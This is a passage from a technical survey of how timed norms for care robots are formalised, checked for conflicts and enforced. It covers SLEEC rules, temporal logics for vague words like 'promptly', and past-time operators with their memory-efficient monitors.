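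The clock for a fallback starts when the earlier deadline passes, so the robot must message the nurse between minutes 30 and 35, as in the interval formula. If the robot predicts at minute 28 that it will be late, messages the nurse immediately and delivers at minute 32, it breaks the rule because it sent the message before the fallback was in force. The definition also requires the trace to have an entry at exactly minute 30. If a log records only events and nothing happened at that minute, the trace has no entry at which the violation can occur, and a message at minute 33 does not count. This is harmless when a program constructs its own traces, but someone checking a robot's log would need to add the missing entry.

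A fallback also changes what counts as compliance. A robot that never brings any medicine, but always messages the nurse in time, complies with the rule. Under this rule the message makes up for the missing medicine, though whether it should is a question for theories of reparation. A designer who wants late deliveries to count as violations should write the deadline and the message as separate rules. The grammar does not allow a fallback after a prohibition, so a designer cannot directly add "otherwise apologise" to the quiet norm.

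Exceptions begin with "unless". One of Feng and colleagues' rules requires a robot to start dressing a patient within 10 minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. Under their definition, an exception applies only if its condition holds at the moment of the trigger, which here is the patient's request. If the curtains are closed then and someone opens them five minutes later, the robot must still start dressing the patient.

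When a rule has several exceptions, the last one that applies takes priority. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates such rules into ordinary propositional logic, which does not represent time. "φ unless ψ in which case χ" becomes (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). In the paper's main example, a robot must open the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, it must instead refuse and explain, but if the user is also highly distressed, it must open them. The translation is enough to work out which obligation applies in the present situation. A planner handles the timing, and it only has to ensure that the curtains open at some point.

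### Finding conflicts between timed rules

Different people often write rules for the same robot, and the time limits alone can make those rules incompatible. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after a request. The robot cannot follow both rules when the user is dressed. If the two time limits were swapped, it could follow both by waiting 30 minutes and opening the curtains in the next ten.

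Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool, SLEECVAL, finds such conflicts by translating rules into tock-CSP, a timed version of the language CSP (communicating sequential processes). CSP describes a system as processes that take part in events, and tock-CSP adds an event called *tock*, which marks the passing of one unit of time. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) uses tock-CSP to give SLEEC rules a formal meaning that covers deadlines and timeouts. When a deadline is reached, no further *tock* can happen until the response occurs. While a prohibition lasts, the forbidden event cannot happen. If both apply to the same event, the combined process may reach a state where neither time nor the robot can proceed. The program FDR searches for such deadlocks and prints the events that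 lead to them.

The printout is hard to read. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) show one that consists of a fall, two readings of an emergency level and a string of *tocks*. They had a language model explain the printouts and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each tried to repair four rules in 25 minutes. Both groups repaired only two of four without the model but all four with it, one group in half the time.

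Feng and colleagues' program, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into first-order logic and passes them to a solver. The first half of the medicine rule becomes "for every request there is a delivery whose time is between the request's time and 30 minutes later". A trace on which nothing happens satisfies all the rules trivially, so the program adds, for each rule in turn, the statement that its trigger occurs. If the solver proves that no trace satisfies the rules and this statement together, the robot cannot follow all the rules once that trigger occurs.

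Such a conflict can involve more than two rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three events. B must happen within 5 hours after A, C must happen within 5 hours after B, and C must not happen within 10 hours after A. If A happens at hour 0, B must happen by hour 5, so C must happen by hour 10, when the ban is still in force. Removing any one of the rules would let the robot keep the other two after A happens. Shortening the ban to 9 hours would also resolve the conflict, provided the robot delays B until after hour 4.

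The same method finds redundant rules. The program removes a rule, adds the statement that somebody breaks it, and checks whether the remaining rules allow this. If they don't, the rule is redundant. For example, if a request must immediately produce a signal, and the curtains must open within 20 minutes of the signal, a separate rule with a 30-minute limit is redundant. If the 20-minute limit is raised to 40 minutes, the separate rule is no longer redundant.

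Many conflicts arise only after a particular sequence of events. To find these, the program looks for a moment when prohibitions cover the rest of a deadline's window. Any conflict it reports this way is real, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some that arise through chains of rules.

The program also treats event names as unrelated unless someone connects them. Suppose a patient on the ward asks for medicine at 13:55 and falls asleep at 14:00, before the robot arrives. The medicine is due by 14:25, but handing it over makes a noise, and the robot must be quiet until 15:00. The robot can keep both norms only by using the fallback, which is to let the deadline pass and silently message the nurse by 14:30. The program cannot detect this clash from the names *DeliverMedicine* and *MakeNoise*. In their paper on language models, Feng and colleagues extend the rule language with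 relations such as "whenever this event occurs, so does that one". A language model proposes the relations, an algorithm removes those that contradict each other, and the stakeholders check the rest.

### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems at stages from early design to deployment. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before running the program. The table leaves out concerns that the stakeholders judged spurious.

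| System | Rules | Conflicts in particular situations | Redundant rules | Concerns the rules fail to prevent | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (home care robot) | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 30.0 |
| ASPEN (forest protection) | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 25.3 |
| AutoCar (self-driving car) | 19 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 27.7 |
| BSN (body sensors) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 46.0 |
| DressAssist (dressing robot) | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20.3 |
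| CSI-Cobot (factory robot arm) | 20 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 25.3 |
| DAISY (emergency triage) | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30.4 |
| DPA (data agreements) | 26 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21.4 |
| SafeSCAD (driver attention) | 28 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 42.4 |

In SafeSCAD, the rules also prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes. Every rule in every system could be followed in at least one situation, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the manual review. Each of the 20 conflicts involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, so people would have had trouble finding them by reading the rules. The stakeholders fixed most problems by adding a rule and very rarely deleted one.

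The totals are less certain than the table suggests. Its entries and the two SafeSCAD problems add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report 40 for what appears to be the same exercise. The people who wrote the rules co-authored the paper but did not build the program. An ordinary laptop checked each set of rules in under a minute, fast enough to use during a meeting.

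### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

ALMI, a wheeled robot with an arm, helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) trace the development of a few of its rules from first draft to working robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within 4 minutes of finding the user on the floor. If the user does not agree to the call, the robot must make no call for 4 minutes.

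Suppose the user falls at 14:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 14:01. The robot must call by 14:03, but the ban lasts until 14:04, so it cannot keep both rules. If the alarm sounds at 14:03 instead, the robot has until 14:05 and can call once the ban ends. The rules conflict only if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, because the ban then covers the whole window for the call.

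Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to 1 minute. In whole minutes, that is the longest ban that always leaves time for the call, because a 2-minute ban would still fail if the fall and the alarm came at the same moment. But the shorter ban also weakens the user's refusal, since after that minute no rule prevents the robot from calling anyway, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have resolved the conflict without this effect. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot applies the rules in operation.

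LEGOS-SLEEC found another fault in the same rule. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rule would have forbidden the robot to call for help when the user needed it most. The revised ban applies only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to check, for example by asking "Are you okay?"

A robot can break its rules even when they are consistent with one another. Calinescu and colleagues also describe checking a robot design in which the engineers had mistakenly given the current task priority over emergencies. The program returned a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the task three *tocks* later and calls for help two *tocks* after that. The call comes five *tocks* after the fall, so more than the permitted four minutes have passed. Four *tocks* would have satisfied the rule, although with one-minute units the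 real delay could have been almost five minutes.

A time unit is harder to choose when the rules cover very different periods. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor readings in fractions of a second. At ten steps per second, a week has more than six million steps.

A missing duration can also cause problems. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) generate SLEEC rules from a model of a body-sensor system's goals. One rule requires outdoor tracking of vital signs to be under way within 300 seconds of its start. Another forbids this tracking when a patient's switch to partial monitoring takes effect. LEGOS-SLEEC reported a conflict, which Silva Junior and colleagues describe as new consent interrupting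 tracking that is already running. But the ban specifies no duration, so under Feng and colleagues' definition it lasts for a single instant. It can stop the system from obeying the first rule only if the switch takes effect at the very end of the 300 seconds, and the system may resume tracking a second later. To protect the patient's choice, the ban would need a duration or an event that ends it.

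### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A robot can also check SLEEC rules during operation. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors the robot's situation, works out which obligations apply and sends them to the robot as tasks that override its other plans. Because the rules are separate from the robot's own software, a hospital could change them without rewriting it.

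Their example is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. Two of its nine rules contain times. When a patient stops exercising, the robot should normally show the next exercise after a one-minute rest. If a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot should wake them gently within five minutes or else alert a nurse, with exceptions for patients in REM sleep and those at risk of low blood sugar.

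De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the program selected the expected obligations every time. The average time from a change in conditions to an instruction for the robot was 76 milliseconds, which hardly matters for deadlines measured in minutes. In tests on artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It averaged about 3 milliseconds for sets the size of the robot's own and about 15 milliseconds for sets the size of AutoCar's.

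These tests show that the program picks the right obligation, but not that the robot fulfils it on time. The rule model can represent delays and deadlines, but the prototype on the humanoid robot does not yet implement them. For example, it can select "wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert a nurse" but has no timer to detect when the five minutes are over. De Sanctis and colleagues plan to add a timer using the waiting and timeout functions of the robot's operating software.

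## Vague time words such as "promptly" and "for a while"

A nurse is more likely to tell the robot "Bring it promptly" or "Keep quiet for a while" than to specify 30 or 60 minutes. STL formulas and SLEEC rules need a number for each of these phrases, so someone has to supply it unless the norm is written in a logic that doesn't require one.

### Requiring only that some limit exists

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, point out that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some limit", even when they don't yet know the limit. Their logic, Prompt-LTL, adds an operator F_P, read "promptly eventually". A system satisfies a formula containing F_P if, for some number k, every trace satisfies the formula with F_P replaced by "within k steps". k can be any size, but it must be the same for every request and every trace.

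Suppose patients ask for medicine one at a time, and the robot takes 1 minute to fulfil the first request, 2 minutes for the second, 3 for the third and so on forever. A delivery follows every request, so G (*request* → F *deliver*) is true. But G (*request* → F_P *deliver*) is false, because for any bound of k minutes, request k + 1 takes longer. A robot that takes exactly three weeks over every delivery satisfies the second formula, with k = 30,240 minutes.

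Each trace can also have its own limit without any single limit covering them all. Suppose the robot vacuums at most once, for one minute, at a time that nobody controls, and is otherwise silent. Every trace eventually reaches permanent silence, but the vacuuming may start arbitrarily late, so no single k covers all the traces. Kupferman and colleagues use a three-state system of this form to show that "eventually" can't safely be used to mean "within some limit".

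For the medicine norm, the shorthand is safe on any model with finitely many situations. If the robot is certain to deliver eventually, it will deliver within as many steps as the model has situations. If it could go longer without delivering, it would have to revisit a situation, and it could then repeat that loop forever and never deliver. With 32,000 situations and one-minute steps, that limit is 22 days.

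To check a system without guessing k, Kupferman and colleagues colour the steps of each trace green and red in alternating blocks. They replace "promptly" with the requirement that the event happen within two blocks, so if no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k steps. They then search for a trace that breaks this requirement and repeats a state within every block. Such blocks can be stretched to any length, so finding such a trace proves that no k is large enough. The check is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain LTL.

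A ward norm written in Prompt-LTL does not fix the bound k, so nobody can establish a breach from the log of a shift, since k might be longer than any wait so far. A designer also cannot write a violation formula in the logic, because it cannot express the negation of F_P.

### Computing the limit from a model or a record

Alur, Etessami and colleagues (1999) had already made the limit a variable in *Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring*. In their logic, the medicine norm is G (*request* → F[≤x] *deliver*), and an algorithm finds the smallest value of x, if any, that makes the formula true of a given model. The quiet norm becomes G (*doze* → G[≤y] ¬*noise*), where the value of interest is the largest y that makes the formula true.

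Zimmermann (2015) proves in *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs* that, for an extension of this logic, raising x or lowering y never makes a true formula false. This is why Prompt-LTL's approach does not help with "for a while". If the norm requires only that some y exists, y = 0 satisfies it, and the robot need only be silent at the instant the patient falls asleep.

Zimmermann's extension limits accumulated cost instead of elapsed steps. A ward could assign zero cost to every minute the patient sleeps, so that only waking minutes count towards the limit. As in the original logic, the same variable may not limit both an "eventually" and an "always", which rules out "Deliver within x minutes, then be quiet for x minutes". Without this restriction, no algorithm could decide in general whether a formula can be satisfied.

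A hospital may have logs of what its robot did but no model of the robot. Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, start from such logs. They replace the numbers in an STL formula with parameters and compute its validity domain, the set of all parameter values for which the log satisfies the formula.

Suppose the robot's last five deliveries took 9, 12, 18, 21 and 26 minutes. The formula G (*request* → F[0,s] *deliver*) is true of this record when s is at least 26, so the tightest limit that fits is 26 minutes. If the robot gets stuck behind a trolley the next day and takes 50 minutes, the tightest limit becomes 50.

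A limit computed this way can never classify any of the deliveries it was computed from as late, so it describes what the robot did, not what it ought to have done. Asarin and colleagues note that they learn from positive examples only, since they observe traces that occur and are given no impossible ones. Positive examples are enough to describe a circuit or a heartbeat, but a norm also needs examples of unacceptable deliveries, and some of the five may be unacceptable. If a nurse says that the deliveries at 21 and 26 minutes came too late and the other three were fine, the limit must be at least 18 minutes and less than 21. Only the nurse's judgement makes this a limit on what ought to happen, and it doesn't settle whether 20 minutes is acceptable.

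Asarin and colleagues also suggest that a value well inside the validity domain may be safer, because the formula then stays true under small disturbances. In the example, that value might be 35 minutes. For a norm, this margin would further loosen a limit that already permits everything.

With two unknown times, there may be no single tightest pair that fits a record. "Go quiet soon and stay quiet for a while" becomes F[0,s] G[0,d] ¬*noise*, evaluated when the patient falls asleep. Suppose a log has one reading per minute for 90 minutes, with noise only at minutes 0 and 21. The longest possible d is 19 minutes if s is 1, and 68 minutes if s is 22. The log does not show whether a short silence straight away or a long one later is better for the patient.

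Asarin and colleagues compute the whole boundary of such trade-offs. For a formula with two unknown times and one unknown threshold, their exact method took 84 seconds on 16 readings and did not finish within ten minutes on 32. An approximate search handled 1,024 readings.

### Degrees of promptness

Most people would not say that a delivery stops being prompt at a particular second. Fuzzy logic represents this gradual change with a membership function, which gives each case a score from 0 to 1. A simple function for "promptly" scores a delivery made after t minutes as 1 up to minute 10, (30 − t)/20 from minute 10 to minute 30, and 0 after that. A ward where longer waits are acceptable might start the decline at minute 20 and end it at minute 60.

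| Delivery after | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, declining from minute 10 to 30 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Score, declining from minute 20 to 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

These scores are not probabilities. Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini (2012), in *Fuzzy Time in LTL*, illustrate the difference with two statements about power cuts. "There will be a power cut tomorrow" is uncertain only until we see what happens tomorrow, whereas "The number of power cuts will be low" is still vague after someone has counted them. Likewise, a delivery after 15 minutes scores 0.75 even when its arrival time is known.

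Their logic has fuzzy operators for "soon", "within t", "lasts t" and "almost always", each with a penalty function that falls from 1 to 0 as the delay or the number of lapses grows. "Within 10", with a penalty that falls steadily over 20 minutes, reproduces the first row of the table. "Lasts" and "almost always" suit the quiet norm. With the same penalty and one reading per minute, a robot that starts vacuuming at minute 56 of the quiet hour scores 0.75 under both "lasts 60" and "almost always for 60". A robot that beeps once, at minute 30, scores 0 under "lasts" and 0.95 under "almost always". "Lasts" gives partial credit only when the silence ends a little early, so the designer has to decide whether "quiet for a while" means unbroken quiet.

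The designer must also choose what "or" means. If the robot brings the medicine at minute 20 and again at minute 25, the deliveries score 0.5 and 0.25. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, "or" takes the larger value, so the robot scores 0.5. In Łukasiewicz's version, "or" adds the values, up to a maximum of 1, so the robot scores 0.75. Two slow deliveries then count as being as prompt as one at minute 15, which seems wrong to me for medicine. Frigeri and colleagues permit both versions. They call their choice of definitions arbitrary but show that it has sensible properties. For example, the relaxed operators never score lower than the strict ones.

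Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply fuzzy logic to the conditions of SLEEC rules but not to their time limits. Their example is the curtain rule that Troquard and colleagues also use. Each garment has a score, and a user wearing one sock and a hat scores 0.23, below the threshold of 0.8, so the robot treats the user as undressed. For distress, the program grades age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, applies a table of rules to the grades and averages the results into one number. A result of 0.635 is above the threshold of 0.6, so the user counts as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains.

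The thresholds are needed because a robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed. A ward that has to decide whether a delivery was prompt also needs a yes-or-no answer. If it uses the first curve with a threshold of 0.6, only deliveries made by minute 18 pass. The same deliveries satisfy F[0,18] *deliver*, so by choosing the curve and threshold, the ward has set an 18-minute deadline.

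### Asking people

The curve could come from the people who give the instructions. For *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*, Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024) ran an online study in which participants read instructions such as "The assignment should start in 30 minutes!" and drew how satisfied they would be with each possible starting time. Trapezoids fitted the drawings best, with satisfaction rising, staying level and then falling, so starting too early can disappoint people as well as starting too late. The results also suggest that people are more lenient about tasks that start further in the future.

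Sucker and colleagues use the curves to schedule several tasks, choosing the starting times that maximize the product of the satisfaction scores. Degrees are more useful here than a sharp limit because the robot can compare how much each task's score would drop with waiting. But a single zero score makes the whole product zero. Suppose two patients ask for medicine at once, each trip takes 15 minutes, and the ward scores deliveries with the first curve above. The earliest the robot can deliver is at minutes 15 and 30, which gives 0.75 × 0 = 0. Every other schedule also gives 0, so the product does not favor delivering even the first medicine sooner. Sucker and colleagues suggest a minimum score above zero for such cases.

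The meaning of a time word also depends on the event. Someone can say "I've just moved house" weeks after moving, but not "I've just had a coffee" weeks after the coffee. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and Eggert, 2025) models words such as "just" and "recently" by combining one distribution for the word with another for the type of event. This model predicted native speakers' judgements about as well as one with a separate distribution for every pair of word and event, and it is easier to extend.

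Such judgements come from surveys. For the benchmark *TRAVELER* (2025), 50 native speakers per survey rated how well four expressions fitted past events. The events were up to two days old for "just" and "recently", and up to a week old for "some time ago" and "long time ago". A hospital could run a similar survey on "promptly" for painkillers, meals and newspapers. It would still have to decide what to do when only half the respondents call 20 minutes prompt.

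"Promptly" may not refer to an amount of time. *PAA* (2026), which assigns probabilities to relations such as "before" and "during", raises the question of whether to tie words like "shortly" to distances in time or to relations between events. On the second reading, "promptly" could mean "before you start anything else". If *begin* marks the start of another task, the rule is G (*request* → (¬*begin* W *deliver*)), which needs no number. However, a robot that does nothing all afternoon also satisfies this formula.

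### How long people will wait

Experiments on waiting also provide numbers, but mostly for waits of seconds. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites older limits for computers, under which most people are willing to wait 2 seconds for a response, lose attention to the task after 10, and give up after more than about 15. *Counting the Wait* (2026), an experiment with on-screen waits of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, cites similar research in which people generally tolerate delays under 10 to 12 seconds but often disengage or suspect a fault by 60.

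People may be more patient with robots. In *Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking*, Stedtler, Fantasia and colleagues (2025) had 17 people play eight rounds of tic-tac-toe against a humanoid robot. In some rounds, the robot's hand paused above the board before placing its ball, for 4 seconds with six participants and 10 seconds with five. The other six participants had no pauses. In an earlier study, the same group found that questionnaire ratings of the interaction's fluency and the robot's likeability did not differ significantly between delay lengths. They suggest that the two-second rule may be too short. However, an experiment with five or six people per condition could easily miss a real difference.

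Questionnaires may also miss effects that show up in behaviour, which is why Stedtler and colleagues went on to measure where the players looked. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made chatbot users less likely to keep asking questions, but this effect did not show up in their votes on the answers. A ward that set its limit by asking patients to rate the robot might therefore choose a longer limit than the patients' behaviour would support.

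Even a perfect measurement of patience would not show how soon the norm requires action. One patient might happily wait 50 minutes for a heart drug that the doctor wants taken within ten, while another might lose patience after waiting five minutes for a vitamin pill.

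## Norms that depend on what has already happened

Suppose a ward requires care robots to knock before entering a patient's room. Two robots each enter a room, one with the trace {knock}, { }, {enter} and the other with the trace { }, { }, {enter}. Both traces end in the same situation, so only the earlier steps show that the second robot broke the rule and the first did not.

A rule that depends only on the present situation cannot distinguish the robot that knocked from the one that didn't, because their present situations are the same. However elaborate the rule is, it gives both robots the same verdict, and one of those verdicts is wrong. A reward that depends only on the present situation causes the same problem for a learning robot. The designer has to either judge the whole trace or add some record of the past to the situation.

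Some norms can be checked without a record of past events. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, mention the ban on passing a red light, for which it is enough to check the light when someone passes it.

### Operators that look back

The operators in the earlier formulas look forward from the moment of evaluation. Past operators look back. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, define them as mirror images of the familiar ones:

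- Y φ (yesterday) is true when there is a previous moment and φ was true then.
- O φ (once) is true when φ is true now or was true at some earlier moment.
- H φ (historically) is true when φ is true now and was true at every earlier moment.
- φ S ψ (since) is true when ψ is true at some moment j, now or earlier, and φ is true at every moment after j up to and including now.

O φ is short for *true* S φ, and H φ is short for ¬O¬φ. The first moment of a trace has no previous moment, so Y φ is false there whatever φ is. The formula ¬Y *true* therefore holds only at the first moment, so we can use it to refer to the start of the trace.

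Clock intervals work as in STL but extend into the past. O[a,b] φ is true at time t when φ was true at some time between t − b and t − a, and H[a,b] φ requires φ to have been true throughout that period. With bounds in minutes, O[0,60] evaluated at 15:00 covers 14:00 to 15:00.

The table shows three norms written with these operators. For the second norm, there is one entry per minute. Four propositions stand for events: *close* (the door closes), *enter* (the robot enters the room), *arrive* (the robot comes to a patient) and *midnight* (a new day begins). *Dismiss* is true when the patient sends the robot away.

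| Norm | Formula | Kept on | Broken on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter only if you have knocked since the door closed | G (*enter* → (¬*close* S *knock*)) | {close}, {knock}, {enter} | {knock}, {close}, {enter} |
| Do not repeat a reminder given in the last hour | G (*remind* → ¬O[1,60] *remind*) | Reminders at 14:00 and 15:01 | Reminders at 14:00 and 15:00 |
| Do not return to someone who has sent you away today | G (*arrive* → ¬(¬*midnight* S *dismiss*)) | {dismiss}, {midnight}, {arrive} | {midnight}, {dismiss}, {arrive} |

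The trace that breaks the first norm contains a knock, but the door closed afterwards. If the formula had O *knock* after the arrow, one knock in the morning would satisfy the norm for every visit for the rest of the day. The formula also requires a knock when the door has been open all day. A ward can exempt this case by adding "∨ H ¬*close*" after the arrow.

In the reminder norm, the interval has to start at 1. If it started at 0, each reminder would count as a repetition of itself, and the robot could never give one. The forward-looking formula G (*remind* → G[1,60] ¬*remind*) is true of exactly the same traces as the backward-looking one. When a robot repeats itself too soon, the part after the arrow fails at the first reminder in the forward version and at the second in the backward version. The backward version is more useful for reporting violations, since the second reminder is the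 one the robot should not have given.

"Today" in the third norm ends at midnight, not 24 hours after the patient sends the robot away. A robot sent away at 23:50 may return at 00:01, whereas a ban based on O[0,1440] *dismiss* would last until 23:51 the next evening. The norm can also conflict with the medicine norm. If a patient sends the robot away at 9:00 and asks for medicine at 14:00, the third norm forbids the robot to bring it before midnight. A ward could let a request lift the ban by replacing ¬*midnight* with ¬(*midnight* ∨ *request*).

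### One bit of memory

A robot can evaluate these formulas without storing its whole history, because the value of a past formula depends only on the present observation and on values from one step earlier. Havelund and Rosu (2002) use this property in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true now exactly when ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. Ghari (2021), in *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications*, adopts the same equivalence as an axiom in a logic where an obligation can hold "since" an agent learned something.

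For the knocking norm, the monitor stores one bit, which starts at 0. At each step, the new bit is 1 if the robot knocks, or if the old bit was 1 and the door does not close. Otherwise it is 0.

| Step | Event | Old bit | New bit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The door closes | 0 | 0 | |
| 2 | The robot knocks | 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | The robot enters | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| 5 | The robot leaves and the door closes | 1 | 0 | |
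| 6 | The robot enters again | 0 | 0 | Broken |

Havelund and Rosu wrote a program that turns any past formula of this kind into monitoring code. It numbers the parts of the formula, computes the innermost ones first and compares their present values with their previous ones. In one example, the formula has nine parts, but the code needs only three of their previous values. In general, one stored bit per temporal operator is enough. Neither the memory nor the time per step grows as the robot runs.

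Clock intervals require more memory. For the reminder norm, the monitor must store the number of minutes since the latest reminder, up to 60, which takes six bits. A window that ends before the present, such as O[30,60] *remind*, requires still more, because the monitor must track an old reminder inside the window as well as newer ones that have yet to enter it.

### What past operators add

Past operators do not let LTL express any new norms if each trace is judged from its first moment. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, cites a 1980 proof of this by Gabbay and colleagues, and *Automaton-based Characterisations of First Order Logic over Infinite Trees* (2026) also credits work by Kamp from 1968. The condition matters because a future formula evaluated in the middle of a trace ignores everything before that point. The survey also notes that past operators make metric temporal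 logic more expressive when time is continuous.

The knocking norm, for example, has a version without past operators: (¬*enter* W *knock*) ∧ G (*close* → (¬*enter* W *knock*)). The robot may not enter before its first knock, and each time the door closes, it may not enter before it knocks again. A designer can also replace a future operator with a past one. The lenient form of the medicine norm, G (*request* → (¬*due* W *deliver*)), is equivalent to G (*due* → ¬(¬*deliver* S (*request* ∧ ¬*deliver*))), which requires that no request is still unanswered when *due* holds.

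The formulas in these pairs are of similar length, but some norms need a much longer formula without past operators. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002) noted in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* that LTL with past operators can be more succinct than LTL without them. Artale and colleagues prove an exponential gap on finite traces. Suppose there are n doors, lights and machines on the ward, and the robot must at some later moment have all of them back as it found them. A formula with past operators can compare each item with its state at the first moment, so its length grows in proportion to n, while the length of any equivalent formula with only future operators grows exponentially.

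The proof uses a related property, that two moments of the trace have the same arrangement of all n items. If a short future formula expressed the original norm, putting F in front of it would give a short formula for this property. But an automaton that recognises the property needs a different state for each set of arrangements that may have occurred so far. There are 2ⁿ arrangements, so there are about 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. The automaton for a formula has at most exponentially many states in the formula's length, so any future formula for the property, and therefore for the norm, must be exponentially long in n.

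Past formulas are sometimes longer than future ones. Reversing a trace turns each past operator into its future counterpart, so the same example read backwards is a norm whose past formula is exponentially longer than its future one. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, report that the best known method for automatically translating full LTL into past formulas takes triply exponential time. Their own method takes singly exponential time but covers only formulas that combine "next" with "eventually" or "next" with "always".

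Some norms take very little memory to check but cannot be expressed in LTL, with either past or future operators. For example, a robot might be required to clean its tray on every second delivery and allowed to clean it on other deliveries too. It could check this norm with one bit that flips at each delivery. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) explains that past LTL covers only the "star-free" languages, which exclude this kind of counting, and adds a parity operator to go beyond them.

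The difficulty comes from the permission to clean at other times. If the robot may clean its tray *only* on every second delivery, LTL can express the norm, because whether the robot cleaned last time determines whether it should clean this time. The formula requires that the robot not clean on the first delivery and that it alternate between cleaning and not cleaning from then on.

### Rule bases with timers and flags

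The case of the two robots counts against rules without memory, but practical rule bases can have memory. Fornara and colleagues' model, T-NORM, uses production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold in the stored data, then change the data in this way". One of their norms concerns Milan, where anyone who enters the limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. T-NORM turns it into three production rules:

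1. When a vehicle enters the area during those hours, create a record that its owner has an obligation, with a deadline 24 hours later.
2. When someone pays for that entry before the deadline, mark the obligation as fulfilled.
3. When the deadline passes and the obligation is not fulfilled, mark it as violated.

For the medicine norm, T-NORM could create a separate record for each request, so the deadlines would be independent and one delivery would not have to count for two requests. The records also identify who must do what, and a single norm can apply to everyone who enters the area, whereas LTL needs separate propositions for each person. Exceptions are written separately from the norms, so a city can exempt ambulances without rewriting the payment rule.

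Fornara and colleagues argue that temporal logics such as LTL have important limits when software must work out how obligations change over time. Havelund and Rosu's monitors partly address this because they update their verdict at every step, but they don't record who has which obligation. Fornara and colleagues tested T-NORM on a prototype after translating their example norms by hand, but they give no figures for its speed or accuracy.

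A rule base can handle the knocking norm with a flag, *knocked*, which it sets when the robot knocks and clears when the door closes. This flag always has the same value as the monitor's bit. *Automated Reasoning in Temporal DL-Lite* (2020) uses a formal version of this technique to remove past operators from formulas. If the translation is allowed to introduce new variables, the resulting formula grows linearly with the original and is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Without new variables, it may grow exponentially.

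The remaining difference is whether a program derives the memory from a formula or a person writes it by hand. Akinkunmi and Babalola's warning about old records that discharge new obligations concerns memory kept by hand. Another of their examples also shows why the difference matters. Nobody may park in a certain place from the moment it starts raining until 15 minutes after the rain stops. With past operators, the norm is G (*parked* → ¬O[0,15] *rain*).

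A programmer who writes the memory by hand needs one rule to set a flag when the rain starts, another to start a timer when it stops, and a third to clear the flag when the timer runs out. The programmer must also remember to cancel the timer if the rain resumes. Otherwise, if the rain stops at 14:00 and resumes at 14:10, the timer clears the flag at 14:15, while it is still raining. The formula can also be wrong, as the reminder norm shows, but the mistake is then in one line rather than in the interaction of several rules.

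A designer who prefers flags can still use the formula G (*knocked* ↔ (¬*close* S *knock*)) to specify when the flag *knocked* should be true, and a model checker can test whether the hand-written rules satisfy the formula. Fornara and colleagues leave such design-time checks to other tools. Their framework can detect that an action is both obligatory and forbidden only when this happens during operation or simulation.

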